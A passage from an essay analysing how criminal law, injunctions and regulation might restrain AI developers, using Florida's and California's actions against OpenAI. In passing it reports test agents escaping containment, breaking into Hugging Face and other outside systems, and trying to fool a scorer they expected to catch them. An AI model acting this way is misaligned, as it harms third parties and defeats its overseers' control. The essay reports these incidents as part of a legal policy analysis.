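State laws are often narrower and require a senior manager to have taken part in the crime or tolerated it. Krook describes a similar rule in Britain, but prefers the Australian idea of "systems intentionality", under which a court works out a company's state of mind from its policies and practices. A developer with a poor safety culture and no proper testing could count as reckless even if none of its employees did. Krook accepts that other countries would have to change their laws to adopt this approach. The approach would largely solve the problem of many hands, though it might also encourage companies to write good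 policies without following them.

A conviction may not hurt a company much, either. In 2020 the California power company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its badly maintained equipment started a wildfire that destroyed the town of Paradise. The fine was about $3.5 million. OpenAI, with revenue of $2 billion a month, takes in that much in about 75 minutes. PG&E paid far more in civil settlements, but prosecutors charged no executive.

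A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes treating every action of an AI system as the deploying company's own. If an offence requires intent, the court would look for intent in the AI. OpenAI would then be guilty of hacking Hugging Face. One critic replied that an owner should pay when his dog bites someone, but that it would be "deranged" to treat him as if he had bitten the person himself. Another doubted that the proposal would change much, because prosecutors probably wouldn't have charged OpenAI if a human employee had carried out the break-in. They could have charged the employee, though, and OpenAI could have fired him.

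### Convicting an executive who didn't know

One doctrine in American law allows an executive to be convicted without proof of intent or recklessness. It began with the case of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a small drug company in Buffalo that had shipped mislabelled and substandard medicines. The jury couldn't agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. The court thought it fairer to put the risk on people who could at least find out about such dangers than on a public that couldn't protect itself.

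The Supreme Court made the rule clearer in 1975, in the case of John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Government inspectors found rats in the company's Philadelphia warehouse and then in its Baltimore one, and wrote to Park about Baltimore. His staff told him they were dealing with it, but the next inspection still found signs of rodents. Park argued that he had to rely on subordinates, but he was convicted and fined $250. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and hadn't done so. An executive can defend himself by showing that he couldn't have prevented the violation even with great care.

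Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine, and it can lead to prison. Jack and Peter DeCoster ran Quality Egg, an Iowa company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010, with nearly 2,000 confirmed illnesses and probably many thousands more. Both pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour of introducing contaminated food into the market. Prosecutors accepted that their investigation had found nobody at the company who knew it was selling contaminated eggs. But tests had repeatedly found salmonella in the barns, and inspectors had found rodents there. In 2015 a judge sentenced each man to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

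An appeals court upheld the sentences by two votes to one. One judge in the majority upheld them because he thought the DeCosters had been negligent, and the dissenting judge thought it unconstitutional to imprison them without proof of a guilty mind. So even this case doesn't firmly establish that an executive can go to prison without fault.

The doctrine can't be used against AI executives yet, because it determines who is liable for an offence but doesn't create one. The DeCosters went to prison because federal law makes it a crime to sell contaminated food, whether or not the seller knows about the contamination. AI law would need a comparable offence, and inspectors would have to be able to identify a breach as easily as they can identify salmonella in an egg. The penalty would probably have to be modest, since American courts usually assume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind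 unless the legislature clearly says otherwise. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, relies on civil penalties instead.

Suppose Congress made it an offence for a developer to let an AI agent reach outside computers during a test without the owners' permission. Under that law, an executive with authority over OpenAI's testing couldn't defend himself over the July break-in by saying that nobody had told him about the alarm of 27 June. He could argue that he was powerless to prevent the escape, but a prosecutor would answer that he could have cancelled the test. If courts always accepted that answer, executives could protect themselves only by running no dangerous tests, and the company would learn less about what its models can do. A sensible law would therefore specify which precautions make a test lawful.

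### Florida's criminal investigation

On 21 April 2026, Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University (Schneider, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*, 2026). The state's theory is that ChatGPT helped the gunman. Under Florida law, someone who aids or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. After prosecutors read Phoenix Ikner's chats, Attorney General James Uthmeier concluded that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

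Words can be enough to make someone an accomplice. Krook cites a 1997 English case where the court said that a man who answers "oh goody" on hearing that his friend plans to kill his wife has encouraged the murder. He also describes Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot that he meant to assassinate the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise". Chail later went to kill her with a crossbow, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason.

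But Uthmeier's comparison assumes intent, which a prosecutor would have to prove. A person who gave Ikner those answers might have understood what he was planning. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, an accomplice must have consciously intended the crime to happen and must have said or done something meant to help, so even gross carelessness isn't enough. ChatGPT isn't a legal person, so the intent would have to belong to OpenAI or someone who works there. Nobody has produced evidence that any employee had read the chats, let alone wanted a shooting.

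OpenAI's arguments in the civil cases would also help it in a criminal case. It denies that it could have known the gunman's plans and argues that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If the chats show only factual answers, the second argument is a strong defence to a charge of aiding murder.

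The state has subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police. It has also asked for charts of senior managers on three dates and a list of everyone who works on ChatGPT. These documents might show that OpenAI was careless, and perhaps who was responsible, but a weak policy on calling the police wouldn't show that anyone wanted to help a killer. They would be more useful for a charge of manslaughter by culpable negligence. But the prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that OpenAI caused the deaths even though the gunman chose to kill. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports that Uthmeier called the inquiry "uncharted territory".

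Uthmeier's office has since widened the investigation to the murders of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, according to *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026). In September he conceded that you "can't lock up a company behind bars", and said his office was looking at what executives knew and intended. The investigation was still open then, and no charges against OpenAI or its executives appear to have followed.

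Uthmeier also asked for a new law. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* describes an offence for companies that own, control or distribute an AI product that takes part in a crime. Penalties would include heavy fines, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of the company's business in Florida. Legislators won't consider it before March 2027 unless someone calls a special session. The request suggests his office isn't confident about existing law, though a prosecutor can reasonably want a clearer statute while pursuing a case under the old one. A new offence couldn't apply to the 2025 shooting because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

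### Krook's offence for systemic harm

Krook wants to remove the need for a guilty mind altogether when AI agents create systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to societies, economies or infrastructure that can spread and may be impossible to reverse. He compares an escaped agent with chemicals that leak from a factory into a river. British law already punishes some pollution without proof of fault. In 1972, for example, Britain's highest court upheld the conviction of a paper maker whose pumps had clogged with leaves and brambles, causing dirty water to overflow into a river. The company, which was fined £20, hadn't known about the overflow.

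Krook argues that strict liability encourages vigilance and deters others. Prosecutors also wouldn't have to find one guilty person among thousands of employees. But he worries that the threat of punishment might not lead to better protection, because developers have tried for years to stop users from tricking models into ignoring their safeguards and still don't know how.

That is a serious problem if the aim is better safeguards, but less so if the aim is to change which systems developers build and run. A developer that can't make a dangerous system safe can still choose not to build or run it, just as a chemical company that can't stop a tank from leaking can keep less poison in it.

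### Nerantzi and Sartor on deterring the machine

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, start from the same gap but do not propose changing criminal law. A "hard AI crime" is conduct by an AI agent that would be a crime if a human did it, where no human is criminally to blame. Their main example is a profit-maximising trading agent that discovers spoofing, which is misleading other traders about demand by placing orders meant to be cancelled. Its designers did not want this and could not reasonably have expected it.

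They think that asking who is to blame leads to a bad choice between punishing people without fault and leaving the crime unpunished. So they propose a separate system that applies to the AI agent itself and aims only to deter. An economist's ideal criminal breaks the law only when he expects to gain from it. Humans are rarely that rational, and they have rights that limit how far the state may use them as examples to others. Neither problem arises with an AI agent that chooses whatever action has the highest expected value and has no moral rights.

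Suppose spoofing would earn the agent $1 million and carries a 10% chance of detection. A penalty of more than $10 million would make spoofing unprofitable on average, because a 10% chance of losing $10 million cancels the expected gain. This would deter an agent that counts the penalty as a cost, even if it feels no guilt and doesn't fear prison.

A human still has to make it do so, however. A project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law therefore suggests that the only people eligible for punishment are those who fail to build such a mechanism into their agents or who delegate to them carelessly. This offence would be based on fault, and an engineer could understand it in advance.

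The plan suits a trading program that calculates how to reach a clear numerical goal better than it suits today's agents, which are built on language models and don't reliably make such calculations. An agent trying to reduce its penalties could also hide its violations better instead of obeying the law, much as agents in the Hugging Face test tried to fool a scorer they expected to catch them.

### Is it fair to punish someone who was careful?

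A criminal fine differs from damages of the same size because a conviction also declares that the defendant did wrong. That declaration seems false if the developer took every reasonable precaution. Nerantzi and Sartor describe the principle that punishment requires guilt as central to criminal law in both the English and continental traditions. German law doesn't allow companies to be convicted of crimes, partly because a company can't be guilty in the way a person can.

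Defenders of strict liability can reply that it removes the incentive to stay ignorant. In the discussion of the no-fault proposal, one participant pointed out that a negligence rule gives both companies and executives that incentive, since a worrying test result could later count against them. But a company that is liable regardless of what it knew would still have a reason to hide accidents from the police.

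In a 1978 pollution case against the city of Sault Ste. Marie, Canada's Supreme Court adopted a compromise. It held that prosecutors needn't prove fault for such offences, but that a defendant who proves it took all reasonable care must be acquitted. The court later ruled out prison for offences that don't allow this defence. For AI, the rule would put the burden of proof on the developer, which has the test results and the engineers. But it shares a weakness Weil finds in negligence law, because a company could take every standard precaution with a system it should never have built and still be acquitted. On balance, it seems fair to fine a company without proof of fault but not to imprison an executive who did everything he reasonably could.

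### Vague offences and bad luck

People are entitled to know what the law forbids before they do it. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that Uthmeier's office did not release the full text of his proposed offence. The published description leaves a lot open, including whether a chatbot that explains how locks work to a man who then burgles a house has participated in the burglary. MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026) quotes Uthmeier's argument that AI "is not a silent tool", but that is also true of a locksmithing teacher, so it does not settle what counts as participation.

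Krook's "systemic risk" has the same problem. American courts can strike down a criminal law for being too vague, and in 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing law about crimes that present "a serious potential risk of physical injury". But the Court objected mainly to making judges estimate the risk of an imaginary typical crime, and said that laws about the risk of a defendant's real conduct are generally acceptable. A legislature could make the law clearer still by naming the conduct it prohibits, such as continuing a test after an alarm shows that agents have escaped. However, narrow rules go out of date quickly. For example, OpenAI's agents found a new way onto the internet the day after testing resumed.

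Luck is harder to remove from punishment. Suppose 100 developers each run a test with a 1% chance of killing someone. On average, one test ends in a death. If the offence requires harm, only that developer's chief executive goes to prison, although the other 99 developers took the same risk. The philosopher David Lewis suggested in 1989 that we could think of this as a lottery. If the sentence is ten years, each executive has in effect received the same punishment, a 1% chance of ten years in prison, or about five weeks on average.

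Lewis's idea makes the difference in treatment easier to accept when all 100 were reckless. It doesn't help if some of them were careful, because a strict-liability offence would put them through the same lottery. An endangerment offence avoids the lottery by making all 100 tests criminal, whether or not anyone dies. It would also allow a prosecution after a near miss, while there are still people to protect. But the prosecutor would have to prove that a test was dangerous long after it ended, without a death as evidence.

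## Can a court stop a developer before harm happens?

A judge can issue an injunction forbidding a dangerous test before it starts, while prosecutors usually act after the test is over. The person asking for the injunction doesn't have to prove a crime or a guilty mind. By mid-November 2026, ten states and four nonprofit groups had asked American courts for injunctions against AI developers, but no judge appears to have ordered a developer to stop training or testing a model.

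### The test for a temporary injunction

A lawsuit can take years. A claimant who fears harm in the meantime can ask for a temporary injunction, also called a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until the case ends. If the harm could happen before the court can hold a hearing on that request, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, which usually lasts a few days or weeks.

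Suppose two neighbours both claim a strip of land with a 200-year-old oak on it, and one of them has booked a tree surgeon for Friday. Under the test that Florida's courts use, the other neighbour would have to show four things:

1. She will probably win the dispute about the land.
2. She will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order. A felled oak won't grow back in her lifetime.
3. Money would not be an adequate remedy.
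4. The order would serve the public interest, or at least not damage it.

Many courts also compare the harm she would face without the order with the harm the order would do to the other side. That comparison favours her, since the tree surgeon can come next year instead.

An AI catastrophe would be irreparable, but a claimant seeking a temporary injunction also has to show that it is likely. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled for the Navy in a case about sonar training off California, which environmental groups said could injure whales. The Court said that a possibility of irreparable harm isn't enough for a temporary injunction. Taken literally, this means that a federal judge who believed a project had a 10% chance of killing everyone should let it continue, because the harm is unlikely.

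States can get injunctions more easily than private claimants can. Florida's courts often presume irreparable harm when the government enforces a law that provides for injunctions. In similar cases, California's courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant if the state will probably win, although the defendant can try to prove otherwise. Private claimants normally also have to post a bond, which covers the defendant's losses if the order was a mistake. OpenAI's revenue is so large that the bond for stopping its new models for six months might be far more than a charity could raise.

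A federal judge has granted a temporary injunction barring OpenAI from using the name "io" for its devices. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026) reports that a company called IYO persuaded the judge that it would probably win its trademark case. The law was familiar, and OpenAI only had to choose another name. Musk asked for much more when he tried to stop OpenAI's conversion to for-profit control while his own suit continued. A judge refused, but refusing a temporary order doesn't decide who is right. According to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, several commentators thought the ruling was worse for OpenAI than the headlines suggested.

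### Stopping a nuisance before it exists

The claimant also needs a law that the developer is breaking or is about to break. Public nuisance is a promising candidate because it covers harm to a whole community and judges can stop some nuisances before they begin. Judges usually want proof that the harm is highly probable.

In the 1970s the company SCA Services buried toxic waste beside the village of Wilsonville, Illinois, partly above an abandoned coal mine. State and federal environmental agencies had approved the site, and no villager had fallen ill. But experts testified that the ground would sink and let the chemicals out. In 1981 the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste, holding that a court can act before an injury occurs if the injury is highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan went further in a separate opinion, arguing that a lower probability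 should be enough when the possible harm is severe. People who want to stop AI developers need something like Ryan's rule, but it did not become law.

Courts can also order a change without an immediate halt. In the early 1970s, the Reserve Mining Company was dumping about 67,000 tons of waste rock a day into Lake Superior, and asbestos-like fibres had turned up in the drinking water of Duluth, Minnesota. A trial judge ordered the company to stop at once, which would have closed a business with more than 3,000 workers. An appeals court lifted that order. In 1975 it held that the evidence gave good reason for concern about public health but didn't show that anyone was likely to get ill. It gave the company a reasonable time to switch to dumping on land. The court could do this partly because the pollution law covered dangers to health as well as proven injuries.

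### Florida's motion

On 28 September 2026, nearly four months after suing OpenAI and Altman, Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction. The order would stop both of them from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Florida also wants to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop the chatbot from using first-person language or prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

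As evidence, Florida cites the Hugging Face break-in, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. It also cites a press report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models misbehaved. That number alone does not prove a continuing danger. The incidents vary in severity, and most of those investigated so far are not known to have hurt anyone (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

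Florida's most unusual argument relies on OpenAI's leaders' own statements. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, quotes the state's lawyers: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." The phrase refers to the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Attorney General Uthmeier said that if Altman meant what he said about slowing down, he could join the state's request.

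This is a good answer to anyone who calls the request extreme, and it makes it awkward for Altman to argue that the danger is imaginary. But a chief executive can support rules for every company without agreeing to rules for his alone. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, made roughly this point when he said OpenAI would work with Florida on policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

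Pusateri also said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. This weakens the case for an urgent order, since a judge may see no need to forbid something that has already stopped. But the pause was the company's own decision, which it can reverse. American courts are often wary of defendants who stop just before a ruling because they could start again afterward.

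A bigger difficulty for Florida is that its lawsuit is mainly about what ChatGPT does to its users. Courts generally grant temporary injunctions to prevent the kind of harm the lawsuit is about, and Florida filed its complaint on 1 June, before the Hugging Face break-in. The request to protect children fits that complaint, but the request to control how OpenAI builds new models doesn't unless the state adds claims about testing or persuades the judge that unsafe development leads to unsafe chatbots. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the motion was still pending on 13 November.

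### California's complaint

California's suit of 16 November 2026 against OpenAI fits the danger better because it is about testing. The state relies on two laws. One forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI broke it by assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control, even as it removed the models' protections and ignored its own policies. The other law lets public officials end a public nuisance. Under that law, Bonta argues that governments, businesses and ordinary people shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments.

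An injunction is meant to prevent future harm, so past incidents matter mainly as evidence of what will happen next. Bonta therefore stresses that the Hugging Face attack wasn't isolated. He alleges that OpenAI and outsiders have since discovered similar attacks by the company's agents on code databases, public information websites and a foreign government's health databases. OpenAI's alleged admission of more than 80 losses of control in testing is also strong evidence that its precautions sometimes fail. That figure would be more useful if we knew how many tests the company ran and how serious the cases were, but Bonta says OpenAI has refused to give him the details. A judge can order the company to hand them over.

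The state is also asking for civil penalties, but these could be trivial. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be at most $200,000, which OpenAI takes in about every four minutes. A court could reach a much larger sum by counting violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

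Bonta calls that order abatement, which means removing the source of a nuisance. For a polluted river, it might require a clean-up. For an AI developer, it could require sealed test environments, staff who watch the agents, and a rule that a run stops when an alarm sounds. Bonta writes that AI could speed up science and strengthen cybersecurity if companies build it safely, and he doesn't treat AI development itself as the nuisance.

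OpenAI has publicly responded that California is singling it out for a problem that every major lab has found. That is a weak defence in nuisance law, where a factory can't keep polluting a river just because the factory upstream does too. OpenAI might do better to argue that nuisance law doesn't apply. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, reasoning that public nuisance law wasn't meant to control how companies make and sell lawful products. Still, an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer during a test is more like a factory's pollution than a product it sells.

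### Two broader requests

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. The nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI want a broader ban. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits are asking a San Francisco judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

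To sue under California's unfair competition law, the nonprofits first have to show that they lost money or property, as private claimants have had to do since 2004. The nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. That may be enough, because in 2023 the state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy.

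People who want courts to stop AI developers before harm occurs rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's estimate that there is a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". He has never defined that phrase precisely, and his estimate covers the whole world's future, so it doesn't measure the risk from any one company's next model.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing may be more useful to the nonprofits. They say the company warned, in a version filed on 10 November, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Lawyers write such filings to protect companies from disappointed investors, so they tend to list every disaster they can think of. But under the third part of the injunction test, a court considers whether money would be an adequate remedy, and it's hard for a company to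 argue that it would be after telling investors that insurers might be unable to cover the damage.

### An order about one user

In April 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe asked a San Francisco court for a much smaller order. She said her former boyfriend had become delusional while using ChatGPT, had stalked and harassed her for months, and had used the chatbot to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026) reports that she wanted OpenAI to cut off his access, prevent him from opening new accounts, and tell her if he tried to get back in. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (Doe, 2026) also asked for a quick exchange of evidence and named Altman as a defendant alongside the company. It is unclear whether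 the judge granted the order.

Judges don't issue restraining orders lightly. Vermont courts, for example, require specific sworn facts showing immediate and irreparable injury. A judge there recited that standard in the case of a man who wanted to stop software updates because he believed they would destroy four autonomous AI entities. Doe's request fits the standard far more easily because she could describe things that had already happened to her and identify both the person responsible and the account he used.

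The order would also place little burden on OpenAI. The weakest part of the order is the ban on new accounts, because a determined user can sign up with another email address, and no company can promise to recognise him every time. Losing a chatbot is a small burden on the user compared with the danger Doe describes, but he wasn't a party to the case, and a judge would want him to have some way to challenge what Doe said about him.

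### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

Courts have already been asked to stop a project because it might destroy the Earth. In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN was finishing near Geneva. Among other things, they feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth. CERN's physicists replied that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years without destroying it.

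The American judge dismissed the suit without deciding who was right, because Wagner and Sancho had relied on a law that requires environmental reviews of major federal projects, and the United States had paid less than a tenth of the collider's cost. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because Wagner had shown only a speculative fear and the American government didn't control the collider. The European Court of Human Rights had already refused to issue an emergency order. Germany's Constitutional Court also rejected a complaint in 2010, and its reasoning is the most helpful of these. It said that a claimant must explain coherently how a feared disaster could happen, however large the disaster would be, because otherwise anyone could stop any research project by inventing a large enough catastrophe.

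*The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the law professor Eric Johnson, asks what a judge should do if such a suit got past the preliminary questions, a question he thought the courts had avoided. A judge can't check the physics. Calling experts doesn't help much either, because nearly everyone who understands the subject is a particle physicist, and particle physicists wanted the collider. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 safety report worked at CERN, though a committee of outside scientists reviewed the report.

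Johnson also noticed that physicists' reasons for thinking colliders were safe kept changing. They had first said that colliders couldn't make black holes at all. When new theories suggested that they might, physicists said the black holes would evaporate at once. After a few people questioned the evaporation, physicists argued that if cosmic rays could create dangerous black holes in dense stars, those stars would have vanished long ago. Each argument may have been better than the last, but a judge could fairly wonder why experts had been so sure before they had the final one.

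His solution was for the judge to study the researchers and their organisation instead of the physics itself. The judge would ask how well established the theory is, whether the researchers worked carefully, whether they had anything to lose by finding a danger, and whether the organisation listens when someone disagrees. Judges routinely ask questions like these, for example when they decide whether a drug company hid a side effect.

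An AI developer would face harder questions than CERN did. CERN's leaders said their machine was safe, while several heads of AI companies say their systems may not be. Developers also have no natural evidence of safety comparable to cosmic rays, because superintelligent software doesn't occur in nature. AI agents have already escaped from tests. A judge following Johnson would want to know why OpenAI's responders let a run continue after the alarm of 27 June, but would also give the company credit for letting outside investigators read its transcripts. These facts don't make human extinction a likely result of the next test, but they do mean that a court can't dismiss every claim about AI as speculation, as the appeals court did with the claim about black holes.

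### A probability that no court can measure

Judge Richard Posner turned the test for a temporary injunction into a formula in 1986. A court should grant the order if

*P* × *H*c > (1 − *P*) × *H*d

where *P* is the chance that the claimant will win at trial, *H*c is the harm to the claimant if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and *H*d is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. If each side has an even chance of winning, the two probabilities cancel out and the judge only has to compare the harms.

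Suppose a state asks a court to order a six-month stop to all work on new frontier models, and the case could go either way at trial. The delay would cost $50 billion in lost profits and lost public benefits. A catastrophe would cost $50 trillion, and the order would remove any risk of one during those months. The order is then worth granting if that risk is above 1 in 1,000 ($50 billion ÷ $50 trillion).

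The state's expert puts the risk at 1 in 100, which gives an expected harm of $500 billion, ten times the cost of the delay. The developer's expert puts it at 1 in 100,000, which gives an expected harm of $500 million, a hundredth of the cost of the delay. Both experts may be honest and leaders in their field. Cross-examination can show that a witness is careless or has been paid to take a side, but it can't establish the true probability of something that has never happened.

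A larger possible harm doesn't make the decision easier. Suppose the catastrophe would kall all 8 billion people, and the judge values each life at $10 million, close to the figure American agencies use when they write safety rules. The loss is then $80,000 trillion, and the order is worth granting if the risk is above about 1 in 1.6 million. No developer could prove that a new technology is safer than that. Virologists and the physicists at CERN couldn't prove it about their work either, so a judge who just multiplied the probability by the loss would have to stop a great deal of research, and would usually rule for whoever described the biggest disaster. The German court's requirement of a coherent account is a sensible first filter, but it removes only the weakest claims, and the better arguments about AI would meet it.

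A narrower order avoids most of this trouble. Suppose that sealing test environments properly and monitoring them around the clock would cost a developer $20 million over six months. Suppose also that without these precautions, there is an even chance that its agents will attack another outsider, causing $60 million of damage on average. The precautions would then prevent $30 million of expected harm, so they would be worth ordering. A judge could estimate these figures from past incidents, without testimony about whether AI could end the world. The order would be inadequate if no test environment can hold a sufficiently capable system, which may be true but is much harder to prove in court.

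### Should a judge decide this?

Some people think judges shouldn't make these decisions, because judges know little about AI and voters can't easily replace them. A judge can partly make up for a lack of knowledge by appointing a neutral expert and taking evidence for weeks. The difficulty of replacing judges is a more serious problem when the order is broad. Halting frontier AI would affect jobs, medicine and national defence, and one judge in Highlands County would be deciding for everybody.

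States also rely on democratic arguments. When Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that make fake nude images, the Minnesota Attorney General replied that the public interest suffers when a judge stops a state from enforcing a law its elected representatives passed. A developer could use the same argument against a state, since no legislature has voted to halt frontier AI. The states' best response is that legislatures did pass the nuisance and consumer protection laws, and wrote them broadly because they couldn't foresee every danger. That response is convincing for an order against hacking other people's computers, which legislatures have clearly forbidden, but less so for an order against building a new model.

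Judges also have to write orders that a company can follow, because a company that disobeys can be punished for contempt of court. An order to keep agents with hacking tools off the internet is clear enough. It is much harder to tell when a model is "aligned with human values", as the eight states want, because there is no agreed way to measure this. An order to do something nobody knows how to do is in practice a ban, and a judge who intends a ban should state that in the order.

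### One state and a worldwide industry

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so California has an obvious interest in how it runs its tests. Florida has a weaker interest in development that happens elsewhere. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. But the ban applied only to sales within California. By the same reasoning, Florida could probably restrict sales within its borders of models built without guardrails. It would have more trouble forbidding a company to train a model in Texas if the company never offers that model to anyone in Florida.

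Florida can reply that an escaped agent can reach a computer in Miami as easily as one in San Francisco. Similarly, pollution can drift in from a neighbouring state, and courts have long allowed states to act against it. This argument would justify an order against letting agents escape, but not control over everything that happens inside the test environment.

### Free speech, again

American courts are especially hostile to orders that forbid speech in advance. In the leading case, Minnesota had treated scandalous newspapers as a public nuisance and obtained an injunction against one in Minneapolis in the 1920s. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1931 that this violated the freedom of the press.

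Florida's request to keep minors off ChatGPT could meet similar resistance. In 2025, Uthmeier asked a federal judge for a temporary injunction to enforce Florida's restrictions on children's social media accounts against Snapchat. He lost because the judge thought the law was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). An order about how a chatbot talks, such as a ban on the word "I", would raise the same constitutional issue more directly.

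Training a model is further from ordinary speech. Developers could cite a federal appeals court's 2000 ruling that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the same court accepted that the government can regulate what code does, and an order to contain agents has nothing to do with anyone's ideas.

In 1979 Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary injunction to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He disliked the idea of silencing the magazine, but thought that wrongly allowing publication could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He couldn't have calculated the probability that the article would cause a nuclear war, and it was surely tiny. However, he could rely on a statute about nuclear secrets, and his order affected only one article.

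### Rivals who are not bound

In the *Progressive* case, a newspaper that the order didn't cover published much the same information six months later, and the government dropped its case. An order against one AI company could fail in the same way. In the example of the six-month halt, suppose rivals carry on, so that the order removes only a tenth of the risk. The halt would then be worth its cost only if the risk were above 1 in 100, ten times the earlier threshold. If the company that has to stop is more careful than its rivals, the order might increase the danger.

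The nonprofits have partly dealt with this objection by suing five companies at once. Stopping together without a court order might be risky for the companies, because competitors who agree to limit their output can break antitrust law. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports a suit claiming that they did this when they agreed to coordinate a slowdown. A court order would be a better defence against such a claim than a private promise. But a judge in San Francisco can't do much about laboratories in China that have no staff or property in the United States, and they would have six more months to catch up.

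The benefit of a narrow order doesn't depend on rivals in this way. If a judge makes OpenAI contain its agents, and that keeps them from breaking into a hospital's computers, the hospital is better off even if every other developer is as careless as before.

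## Should governments restrain developers before harm happens?

A judge can bind only the companies in the case, and must rely on laws that legislators mostly wrote before frontier AI existed. Legislators can make new rules for every developer in their jurisdiction before anyone sues. But rules cost money and delay useful things, so they are worth having only if they do something that the threat of a lawsuit can't.

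### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared two ways of making people careful. Under liability, they choose their own precautions and pay if they hurt someone, while under regulation an authority sets the precautions in advance. Shavell thought the choice should depend on who knows more about the risk, whether the person creating it could pay for the harm, whether that person might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

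Companies usually know more about the risks they create than officials do, which is a reason to make them liable for harm rather than regulate them in advance. A factory owner who expects to pay for injuries has a reason to use what he knows about his machines. An official who knows less may demand expensive precautions that do nothing and overlook cheap ones that work. Much of this applies to AI. For example, OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' message board almost two months before the company told the public about the break-in.

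But Shavell acknowledged that an authority sometimes knows more about a risk than companies do, because no single company has enough reason to pay for the necessary research. This is partly true of research on controlling advanced AI, and governments also have secret information about biological weapons and foreign hackers. A developer probably knows most about the weaknesses in its own test environment, while a government may know more about what a terrorist could do with the model.

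Ability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit both favour regulation here, and a simple formula combines them. If a company with wealth *W* has a probability *p* of causing a harm of size *H*, and its victims have a probability *q* of suing successfully, the bill it expects is

*p* × *q* × min(*H*, *W*)

where min(*H*, *W*) is the smaller of the two amounts. Suppose a company worth as much as OpenAI ($852 billion) creates the risk from the punitive damages example, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, or $1 billion of expected harm. If victims have an even chance of winning, the company expects to pay about $43 million, or 4% of that. A safeguard that removed the risk for $200 million would be a bargain for everyone else, but the company would lose money by buying it.

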